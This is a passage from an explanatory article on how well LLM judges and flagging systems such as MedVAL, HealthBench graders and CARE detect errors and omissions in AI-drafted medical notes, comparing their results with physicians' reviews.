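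GPT-5's 90.7% isn't comparable with the location accuracies of 76.7% and 64.6% that Iwase and colleagues list beside it for the two doctors. The doctors' scores cover all texts, including correct ones, and a doctor who wrongly flags a correct text loses credit for location too, so location accuracy can't exceed flag accuracy. If we count GPT-5's false alarms in the same way, its location accuracy falls to between 67% and 72%, which is between the two doctors' scores.

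A hospital that applied automatic corrections without review could add invented test results to its records. In one false alarm, GPT-5 changed a correct text about a woman with muscle weakness and a rash. The text said that she was diagnosed with dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of the muscles and skin, and that two routine blood tests were normal. GPT-5 rewrote the sentence to say that tests had also found raised muscle enzymes. Doctors would expect that result in this disease, but nobody had reported it.

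MedGuards reduces mistakes by having two LLM agents judge each text separately. If they disagree, a third agent decides based on their reasoning and stated confidence. With the Chinese model Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro, this raised flag accuracy on MEDEC from 69.6% to 77.0%, again between the two doctors' scores. None of these models is current, and the newest ones may do considerably better.

### MedVAL-Bench: how risky is this draft?

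MedVAL-Bench is closer than MEDEC to the work of reviewing an AI's draft, because it usually gives the reader a source to check against and MEDEC doesn't. In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) collected 840 LLM outputs from six tasks: answering questions about medication, summarising patients' questions, summarising radiology findings, rewriting radiology reports for patients, translating accounts of hospital stays into Spanish, and drafting an assessment and plan from a doctor-patient conversation. Twelve physicians compared the outputs with their inputs and graded the risk.

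| Level | Risk | What should happen to the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | Expert review is unnecessary |
| 2 | Low | Expert review is optional |
| 3 | Moderate | An expert must review it |
| 4 | High | An expert must rewrite it |

The researchers treat levels 1 and 2 as safe to use and levels 3 and 4 as unsafe. These levels are more useful to a hospital than a quality score because staff can tell from each level what to do next.

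To get a range of risk levels, the researchers randomly instructed the LLM to write either a faithful text or one with mild, moderate or serious errors. The LLMs often did not follow these instructions, so the outputs contain both planted and natural errors. The answer key is the physician's grade of the finished text rather than the requested error level.

More than one physician graded 90 of the outputs, 15 from each task, and only one physician graded each of the other 750. Agreement on the 90 was 0.848 on Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows for more than two raters, and 0.754 for the simpler division into safe and unsafe. It was highest for the Spanish translations (0.943) and lowest for the condensed queries (0.560). These figures are much higher than most of those for clinicians' ratings of notes, probably in part because the physicians had a detailed scale, many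 of the sources were only a few sentences long, and some of the planted errors were meant to be dangerous.

### Training a judge without physicians' labels

MedVAL is also the name of a method for training an LLM to do this grading. It uses no physicians' grades for training:

1. GPT-4o produces a clean text from each input and a damaged version with a chosen level of error, d, from 0 (none) to 1 (serious).
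2. GPT-4o then acts as a judge and estimates the damage in each version. Call its estimates a for the clean text and b for the damaged one.
3. The researchers keep the pair only if the estimates are close enough to what they should be.
4. They train another model, or GPT-4o itself, on the pairs that remain.

The third step uses a consistency score:

M = 1 − [a² + (b − d)² + (b − a − d)²] / 6

The first two terms penalise wrong estimates for each version, and the last penalises a wrong gap between them. Dividing by 6, the largest possible value of the bracket, keeps M between 0 and 1. Suppose d is 0.67 and the judge gives the clean text 0. If it gives the damaged text 0.33, M is 0.96, and the pair passes the threshold of 0.9. If it detects no errors in the damaged text and gives it 0 too, M is 0.85, and the researchers discard the pair. They kept 1,131 of 2,000 examples.

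The filter sensibly removes cases in which GPT-4o failed to add the requested error, but it also removes cases in which GPT-4o added an error and then failed to notice it. A model trained on the remaining cases may therefore learn little about the errors that GPT-4o tends to miss. The researchers did not test this, though they found that filtering gave better results than training on all the cases.

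| Model | Unsafe outputs caught, before and after training | Safe outputs flagged, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.6% → 91.9% | 4.0% → 44.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.8% → 83.9% | 35.7% → 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% → 79.2% | 13.9% → 9.4% |

Training raised the five models' average F1 for classifying text as safe or unsafe from 66.2% to 82.8%. Much of this gain came from Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model that had flagged almost nothing before training. Without it, the average rose from 78.9% to 83.3%. Training made GPT-4o less likely to flag text, but its overall accuracy stayed at about 84%. The method's clearest benefit is for hospitals that want to run a small model on their own computers instead of sending records to an AI company.

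Choosing the exact risk level was harder. GPT-4o had the best F1 on the four-level scale, at 58.7% after training. The researchers compared it with a single physician on the 90 outputs that several physicians had graded, using the majority grade as the standard. The model was non-inferior, meaning they could rule out its F1 being more than five points below the physician's. The test was fairly demanding because the physician's own grade counted towards the majority, but 90 outputs from six very different tasks are too few to show that the model matches a physician on each task.

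### HealthBench: scoring answers by physicians' criteria

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), it contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, and 262 physicians practising in 60 countries helped build it. They wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with about 48,000 criteria across all the rubrics. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion is worth a positive or negative number of points, and an answer either meets it or doesn't. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

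As an invented example, take the woman on apixaban who writes that her stools have turned black. Her rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Tells her to seek care at once | +10 |
| Explains that apixaban makes bleeding more likely | +5 |
| Asks about dizziness or fainting | +3 |
| Uses plain language | +2 |
| Assures her that iron tablets are the cause | −8 |

A reply that meets every criterion except the first would earn 2 of 20 points, or 10%. A reply that only told her to go to hospital now would earn 12 points, or 60%. The safe reply scores much higher, but loses 40% of the points for being brief.

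GPT-4.1, an LLM, grades each answer one criterion at a time. This avoids much of the trouble that LLM judges have with omissions, because a physician has already written down what a good answer should contain. But each case needs its own rubric, so a clinic can't use this method to screen new drafts unless someone or something writes the criteria first.

### Does the grader agree with physicians?

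OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grading with physicians' verdicts on 34 criteria shared by many conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the model agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another. GPT-4.1's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews, repeated the check on a sample of the verdicts and got 0.707.

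The physicians' agreement was modest. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians, usually two for each answer and criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The rate ranged from 19.2% for criteria on expressing uncertainty to 30.0% for criteria on seeking more context, and was 25.8% for emergency referrals, where a mistake could be fatal.

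The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two raters who did so at random would agree in about 65% of cases, so the physicians' 77.5% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.36. It also corresponds to a macro-F1 of about 0.68 between two physicians, slightly below GPT-4.1's 0.709. These conversions are rough, but they support OpenAI's claim. However, a grader that matches physicians may be wrong as often as they are. When two physicians disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, at least one is wrong, so the average physician must have been wrong at least 11% of the time.

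As with the ratings of AI scribes, random mistakes matter less in a model's overall score, which averages thousands of verdicts, but systematic mistakes don't cancel out. For example, if the grader tends to score long answers too highly, models that write long answers will get inflated scores.

### Whether physicians could improve the answers

OpenAI also tested whether physicians could write better answers than its models, with and without a model's answer to start from. According to The Decoder, physicians who worked alone scored lowest. Physicians could raise the scores of answers from September 2024 models by editing them, but by April 2025 the newer models, o3 and GPT-4.1, outscored the physicians without human help.

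This suggests that a clinician's edits do not always improve an AI's text, but it is weaker evidence about safety. HealthBench rewards thorough answers, and physicians used to writing short messages may have left out points that a rubric counted. A physician who corrected one dangerous sentence and changed nothing else would gain only the points for that sentence. In the Kyoto trial, by contrast, specialists preferred the edited drafts to the unedited ones, but they were judging finished hospital documents, a different kind of text.

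Scores have since risen quickly. OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT-4o, 41.8% for o1 and 59.8% for o3. Scores also depend heavily on the criteria. Seven models scored between 82.6% and 92.8% on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that at least two physicians had validated. The grader may matter too. Warner and colleagues used the cheaper GPT-5 mini as the grader instead of GPT-4.1, so their HealthBench scores aren't strictly comparable with OpenAI's. GPT-5.2 ranked first in their group of open-ended benchmarks, which includes HealthBench.

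OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* says it covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 outperformed physicians who had unlimited time and web access. This addresses the objection that physicians in the earlier comparison were rushed or couldn't look things up. But OpenAI designed both the test and the model, and a high score for writing answers doesn't show that a model can find errors in someone else's answers.

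### Physicians' mistakes in the answer key

If clinicians miss many errors in AI-written text, they may also miss them when labelling a benchmark. MedVAL-Bench is the most at risk of the three because its answer key consists of physicians' grades. Errors missing from the key matter more as the judges being tested improve. Suppose 100 of 200 outputs are unsafe, but the physician who labels them recognises only 80. A perfect judge would flag all 100, but 20 of those flags would count as false alarms, so its accuracy would be 90%. A judge that missed the same 20 unsafe outputs as the physician would score 100%.

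HealthBench has a similar weakness at an earlier stage, when physicians write the rubrics. If the physician didn't think of a danger, an answer that ignores it loses no points. *GAPS* (2025), which describes a rival benchmark, objects that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without a stated basis in medical evidence. It proposes generating criteria from clinical guidelines instead. That would make them easier to justify, but guidelines can't cover every detail of an individual patient's message.

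The obvious remedy is to use several labellers, although a second labeller, like a second reviewer, helps little with errors that nearly all physicians overlook. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, had separate groups of 90 and 45 physicians grade the same answers. Its automated judge had a macro-F1 of 0.779 against one group and 0.738 against the other, so a judge's measured quality depends somewhat on which physicians it is compared with. *MedErrBench* (2026), a successor to MEDEC in English, Arabic and Chinese, had two clinicians independently review every text, according to Iwase and colleagues.

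Planting errors deals with that problem more directly. MEDEC's answer key lists a wrong diagnosis because someone inserted it, whether or not any doctor can find it. But planting errors in some texts doesn't establish that the others are free of them, and clinicians' own notes have already proved unreliable as a standard for judging AI scribes.

Iwase and colleagues had an LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, screen MEDEC's 597 exam-based test texts for defects, and it rejected 139 of them (23%). It classed the error as ambiguous in 98. One supposedly correct text gave a patient's height as "5 ft 40 in". Another gave an LDL cholesterol value of 130, although its other figures implied 208. A model that correctly flagged either text would lose marks. No clinician systematically checked the rejections, so some may be mistaken. However, there is separate evidence of errors in MedQA, the source of the underlying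 exam questions. In *LLMEval-Med* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), physicians checked samples from several datasets and judged only 70% of the MedQA items factually correct. MEDEC's annotators tried to exclude faulty questions, so the share of correct items in MEDEC is probably higher.

Flawed texts explain only part of GPT-5's high false-alarm rate. On the 458 texts that passed the screen, its results imply that it still flagged between 44% and 50% of the correct ones.

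### Planted errors and natural ones

An error that researchers invent may be easier or harder to find than one an AI scribe makes. In MEDEC's hospital notes, for example, every planted error contradicts at least two other statements. If an AI scribe records "ibuprofen as needed" when the doctor advised against it, the error may contradict nothing else in the note. MEDEC also contains no omissions, so a high score on it doesn't show whether a judge would notice that apixaban is missing.

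MedVAL-Bench does include omissions, and its natural errors make it more realistic. But fabricated claims account for 45.7% of its errors and missing claims for only 14.0%, whereas in several audits of AI scribes, most errors were omissions. A hospital that chose a judge by its MedVAL-Bench score would be selecting more for skill at spotting fabricated claims than missing ones.

The two benchmarks also show that a model's score on one can carry over poorly to the other. GPT-4o correctly classified 84.6% of MedVAL-Bench outputs as safe or unsafe, but judged only 58.0% of MEDEC texts correctly. MedVAL training raised its MEDEC accuracy to 63.3%. MedVAL-Bench mostly tests whether a text matches its source, while MEDEC mostly tests whether the medicine makes sense.

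Models may also score higher on MEDEC because they saw some of its text during training. Most of MEDEC is based on public exam questions, while access to the hospital notes requires a data agreement. Consistent with this, o1-preview's accuracy was 73% on the exam texts and 58% on the hospital notes. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the hospital notes (75%, versus 68% on the exam texts), as did Doctor 2. The hospital notes may instead be harder for some readers than for others.

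Planted errors are still useful. An answer key can't include natural errors that nobody has found, and serious natural errors are too rare to collect quickly. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error, a hospital would have to examine about 2,000 drafts closely to find 100, but it could plant 100 in an afternoon. A system that misses many planted errors of a kind the hospital cares about is a poor candidate for catching real ones, though success on planted errors doesn't prove that a system will catch real ones.

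### From a benchmark to a particular clinic

Benchmarks usually contain far more errors than real work does. About 56% of the outputs in MedVAL-Bench are unsafe. Given GPT-4o's catch rate and false-alarm rate before training, 88% of its flags on the benchmark would be right. Suppose a clinic's drafts are unsafe only 5% of the time, close to the share of notes in which physicians in the Davis pilot noticed a serious error. At the same rates, GPT-4o would catch 42 of the 50 unsafe drafts in every 1,000 and wrongly flag 132 of the 950 safe ones, so only about a quarter of its flags would be right.

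In practice those rates would probably change too. A clinic may have longer consultations than the benchmark, worse microphones or patients with different accents, and the experience with Fox's AI judges shows that a threshold set on one collection of notes can fail on another. A benchmark also measures only whether errors are flagged, not whether a busy doctor reads the warning, believes it and corrects the note properly. Aali and colleagues call for tests on outputs in real use and for prospective studies in clinics.

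A hospital could answer this objection by validating the system locally after the benchmark has narrowed the choice. It could plant errors, including omissions, in copies of its own scribe's notes and measure how many the judge catches. If the judge caught 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval would be about eight percentage points either way, which is precise enough to reject a bad judge but not to separate two good ones. The hospital would then need to run the judge on unaltered notes and have clinicians check a random sample of both the flagged and the unflagged ones against the recordings. Checking only the flagged notes would reveal false alarms but none of the errors the judge missed.

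## Flagging suspect sentences for the clinician: the CARE study

An LLM judge can score every sentence in a draft, but a hospital still has to decide which scores should trigger a warning. A lenient cut-off lets errors into the record, while a strict one makes clinicians re-check nearly everything. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets the cut-off to meet a limit on missed errors that the hospital chooses in advance. It puts red flags on summary sentences that the source may not support, and blue flags on source sentences that the summary may have wrongly left out. The blue flags are more ambitious, because Fox and colleagues found that LLM judges are weak at noticing omissions.

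### Labels, scores and thresholds

CARE needs calibration documents, which are summaries and their sources from the kind of work the hospital does. It has three steps:

1. A strong model, GPT-5, labels the calibration documents. It decides whether the source supports each summary sentence, whether each source sentence is important, and whether the summary covers it. A human-written summary of the same source guides its view of what is important. A source sentence that is important but not covered counts as an omission.
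2. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, rates the same sentences without seeing the human-written summary. It rates each one five times on a three-level scale worth 1, 0.5 or 0, and CARE averages the ratings.
3. The software compares the scores with the labels and sets thresholds that keep missed errors within the limit.

After that, only the cheaper model has to process new documents. Suppose it labels a summary sentence supported three times and partly supported twice. The average score is 0.8, so CARE flags the sentence only if the threshold is at least 0.8.

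The researchers tested CARE on summaries of chest X-ray reports, doctor-patient conversations, two collections of hospital records, and research articles. An older open-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote the summaries. The researchers set the limit at 15% for both kinds of error as a moderate example, not as a clinical recommendation.

### The rule for hallucinations

Let n be the number of calibration documents, α the limit, and R the share of documents in which a given threshold leaves at least one hallucination unflagged. CARE chooses the threshold with the fewest flags for which

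(n/(n+1))R + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

Since nR is the number of documents that fail, the left side is (failures + 1)/(n + 1). The formula adds the next, unseen document to the calibration set and counts it as a failure. With n = 350 and α = 0.15, failures + 1 cannot exceed 0.15 × 351, or 52.65, so at most 51 calibration documents may contain an unflagged hallucination. Without the extra document, the limit would be 52. The correction matters more in small samples. With ten calibration documents, it lowers the limit from one failure to none.

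On new documents, the average share of summaries with an unflagged hallucination ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%, depending on the kind of document. With existing detectors at a default threshold of 0.5, the share exceeded 15% in five of seven tests. A hospital could also meet the limit by rejecting every doubtful summary, but it would have to discard 28% to 84% of all summaries.

### Why omissions need two thresholds

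A source sentence should get a blue flag only if it seems both important and missing from the summary, so CARE needs a threshold for each. Setting them one at a time doesn't work, because the second threshold adds to the omissions missed by the first. Suppose the calibration documents contain 100 omissions, and the importance threshold leaves 12 unflagged, within the limit. If the second threshold then removes the flags from 20 more because the summary seems to mention them, 32 go unflagged. When Bedi and colleagues set the thresholds this way, the average share of omissions missed rose to between 19% and 50%.

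Flagging sentences by importance alone would be safe, but it would waste clinicians' time on important sentences that the summary already covers. For the conversations, it would flag 57% of the source instead of 29%.

CARE therefore tests pairs of thresholds in an order fixed beforehand, starting with pairs that flag almost everything, and stops at the first pair that fails a statistical test. From those that passed, it uses the pair that flags the fewest sentences. Simply picking the best-looking of all 441 pairs would be unreliable, since some would look safe by luck. The test requires 95% confidence, which takes at least 19 calibration documents at a 15% limit (0.85^19 is just under 0.05). With fewer documents, CARE flags the entire source.

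### What the guarantee covers

Under the hallucination limit, at most 15% of summaries should contain a hallucination that CARE fails to flag. Under the omission limit, CARE should miss an average of at most 15% of the omissions in each document. A long record can contain many omissions, so the omission limit allows most long documents to have at least one that is unflagged. In the two collections of hospital records, 63% and 94% of documents had at least one unflagged omission. The limit also gives every omission equal weight, so leaving out a blood thinner counts the same as leaving out a normal finding.

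Both limits apply to the average across documents like those used for calibration, and CARE can miss far more in an individual document. In the conversations, it missed an average of 5.7% of omissions, but in about one document in 20 it missed at least half. CARE also missed too many hallucinations in long discharge records (17.5% of summaries) when its thresholds had been set on short ones.

The guarantee is also relative to GPT-5's labels. To check those labels, two clinicians independently labelled 46 of the documents. The table gives F1 for the errors themselves, and comparisons with GPT-5 are averaged over the two clinicians.

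| Error and source | GPT-5 and a clinician | Two clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omissions, hospital records | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Omissions, conversations | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Hallucinations, hospital records | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Hallucinations, conversations | 0.56 | 0.80 |

GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians about omissions nearly as well as they agreed with each other. It was more lenient than the clinicians about hallucinations in summaries of conversations, flagging only 48% of the sentences they marked. Each row of the table is based on only 15 or 16 documents.

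CARE still flagged 88% of the sentences that the clinicians labelled as hallucinated (73 of 83, counting each clinician's marks separately). But it missed at least one in three or four of the 15 conversation summaries, depending on the clinician. That is 20% or 27%, above the 15% limit, though 15 documents are too few to show that the true rate is above it.

One published example suggests that the labels can also make CARE look worse than it is. In the summary of a 58-year-old man's visit to his doctor about breathlessness, CARE flagged six of the 33 sentences, and four of those flags were false alarms according to GPT-5's labels. But one of those four sentences told the man to schedule a follow-up appointment, which nobody mentions in the transcript, so that flag seems correct.

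Errors that both GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini miss are more worrying. Of 19 hallucinations that GPT-5 missed in the conversation summaries, GPT-5-mini gave seven a perfect support score, so only a threshold that flagged every sentence would have caught them. A hospital could avoid depending on GPT-5 by having its own clinicians label the calibration documents. Bedi and colleagues found that 50 to 100 documents gave thresholds nearly as efficient as those from the full set.

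### How much text clinicians have to read

| Source | Summary sentences flagged | Hallucinations caught | Source sentences flagged | Omissions caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-ray reports | 24% | 83% | 26% (2 of 8) | 90% |
| Conversations | 14% | 88% | 29% (15 of 52) | 89% |
| Hospital records, public | 14% | 86% | 62% (71 of 115) | 90% |
| Hospital records, private | 23% | 95% | 66% (236 of 359) | 91% |
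| Research articles | 8% | 86% | 72% (122 of 169) | 92% |

The red flags seem manageable, at one to eight sentences per summary. The blue flags are manageable for short sources, but on long ones they cover most of the text. The highest figure, 72%, is for research articles, but the 62% and 66% for hospital records are still high. In the clinician study described below, reviews took about eight seconds per source sentence, including editing, so 236 sentences would take about half an hour.

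Most of the blue flags are probably false alarms. GPT-5 found about 17 omissions per record in the sample of public hospital records that clinicians also labelled. If that is typical, only about one in five of CARE's 71 flags per record marks an omission.

Clinicians would have fewer flagged sentences to read if hospitals accepted more missed errors. On the public hospital records, thresholds chosen for the best F1 flagged 30 sentences per record instead of 71, but the average share of omissions missed rose from 10% to 40%. Bedi and colleagues suggest a low limit on missed errors where missed content is harmful, such as in medication plans at discharge, and a higher one where a later reader still checks the source. That seems sensible, but a hospital would also need to know how serious the additional missed omissions are, which CARE's percentages don't show because they count all omissions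 equally.

A better judge would reduce the clinician's work without missing more errors. When the researchers replaced GPT-5-mini with the small model Qwen3.5-4B as the judge, CARE kept hallucinations within the limit by flagging every summary sentence, which made the flags useless. The number of flags also depends on which model writes the summary. CARE flagged 62% of sentences in the conversation summaries written by GPT-5, compared with 14% for Llama, possibly because GPT-5 made more inferences that the judge rated as only partly supported. Hospitals that use newer models could therefore face far more red flags than the table suggests.

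Re-checking the flags may help. In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, an LLM screened 1,000 radiology reports. Adding two steps, one of which re-examined each flag, cut the number of reports people had to review from 192 to 88, while the number of errors found barely changed.

### Three clinicians and 75 reviews

The researchers tested whether the flags help by having three clinicians each review 25 summaries of conversations or hospital records. For each one, the clinicians highlighted important source sentences that the summary had left out and then edited the summary. The researchers randomly chose which reviews came with flags.

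| | Without flags (38 reviews) | With flags (37 reviews) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omissions the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions the clinician highlighted or CARE flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Hallucinated sentences removed or rewritten | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The study's main result is the rise from 50.4% to 79.0%, but the 79.0% includes every omission that CARE flagged, whether or not the clinician responded to it. CARE's flags alone covered 56.7% of omissions, and the clinicians found another 22.3%. The clinicians highlighted 60.3% themselves. CARE flagged the remaining 18.7%, about a third of all the omissions it flagged, but the clinicians did not highlight them. A clinician might have seen no need to highlight a sentence that already had a flag, considered it unimportant, or overlooked it. The study didn't record whether clinicians accepted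 or rejected each flag, so we can't tell which.

The clinicians' own gain of 9.9 points could be due to chance (p = 0.08). It also varied by person. One clinician improved from 70% to 71%, another from 63% to 76%, and the third from 20% to 33%.

These percentages aren't pure catch rates either, because they measure clinicians against GPT-5's labels. Without flags, only 15% of the sentences clinicians highlighted were labeled as omissions. The clinicians' view of what the summaries should have included evidently differed from GPT-5's labels, and they may sometimes have been right.

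The evidence on hallucinations is weaker. Clinicians corrected more of them in the reviews with flags, but they edited 51% of the hallucinated sentences that had a flag and 58% of those that didn't. The flags therefore probably don't explain the improvement.

The edited summaries matter most because they would enter the record. When GPT-5 labelled 70 of them again, editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags, so by this measure the flags made no difference to the final text. No clinician scored the edited summaries, so the flags may have had a benefit that GPT-5 didn't detect.

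The clinicians rated their trust in the flags at 3.8 out of 5, and the helpfulness of the hallucination and omission flags at 3.7 and 3.5. These averages come from six responses, two from each clinician, and all three clinicians co-authored the paper.

The study also used an earlier version of CARE, which showed an average of 25 omission flags per review. At the published thresholds, the same mix of documents would have averaged about 47 flags per review. Those thresholds would catch more omissions, but review time might no longer stay the same.

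### Whether clinicians would neglect unflagged text

Flags save time mainly if clinicians read the rest of the text less carefully. In a pilot described in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports with urgent cases marked. Review time didn't fall, because they still had to verify everything. But clinicians who check only the flagged sentences will miss any errors the software didn't flag.

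*SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a method for highlighting uncertain passages, warns that readers may reasonably assume that someone has checked the unhighlighted text. Similarly, a chatbot user interviewed by Warren, Eser and colleagues for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) took a high-confidence label to mean that the AI had already verified the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

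The eye-tracking study of breast-screening readers suggested the same danger with medical images. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) tested whether warnings help by having people without medical training search mammograms with computer marks that were sometimes wrong. A mild warning that wrong marks could make them miss cancers had no effect. A strong warning reduced misses when half the images contained a mass, but not when only a tenth did. Serious errors in medical notes are probably rare too, so a warning on the screen may not be enough.

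Relying on flags can still help if they miss very little. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* (Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues, 2026), two specialists read 249 videos of the small intestine with and without AI marks. With the marks, they recorded only lesions that the AI had marked, although they could examine every frame. They still found 98.8% of known lesions, up from 86.4% without the marks, and took four minutes less per video. The flags in the CARE study covered only 56.7% of omissions, so clinicians who relied on them as completely would have caught little more than the 50.4% they caught without flags.

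The CARE study was not designed to test for over-reliance, which Bedi and colleagues leave to future work, but its results show no obvious sign that clinicians neglected what the flags missed. CARE's flags missed 43.3% of omissions. Clinicians found about half of these (22.3% of all omissions), close to the 50.4% of omissions they found without any flags. The comparison is rough, since the omissions that CARE missed may have been easier or harder to spot than the rest. The clinicians were also told to look for omissions and, as co-authors, presumably knew that the system was fallible, so busy doctors who have used the flags for months may behave differently.

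False flags carry a different risk, as they do with confidence signals for diagnostic advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. A red flag on a correct sentence might similarly lead a junior doctor to delete it, introducing an omission.

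Researchers could test this directly by planting errors, leaving some unflagged, and comparing how often clinicians catch the unflagged ones when other sentences have flags and when none do. They could also flag correct sentences and count how many of those sentences clinicians delete.
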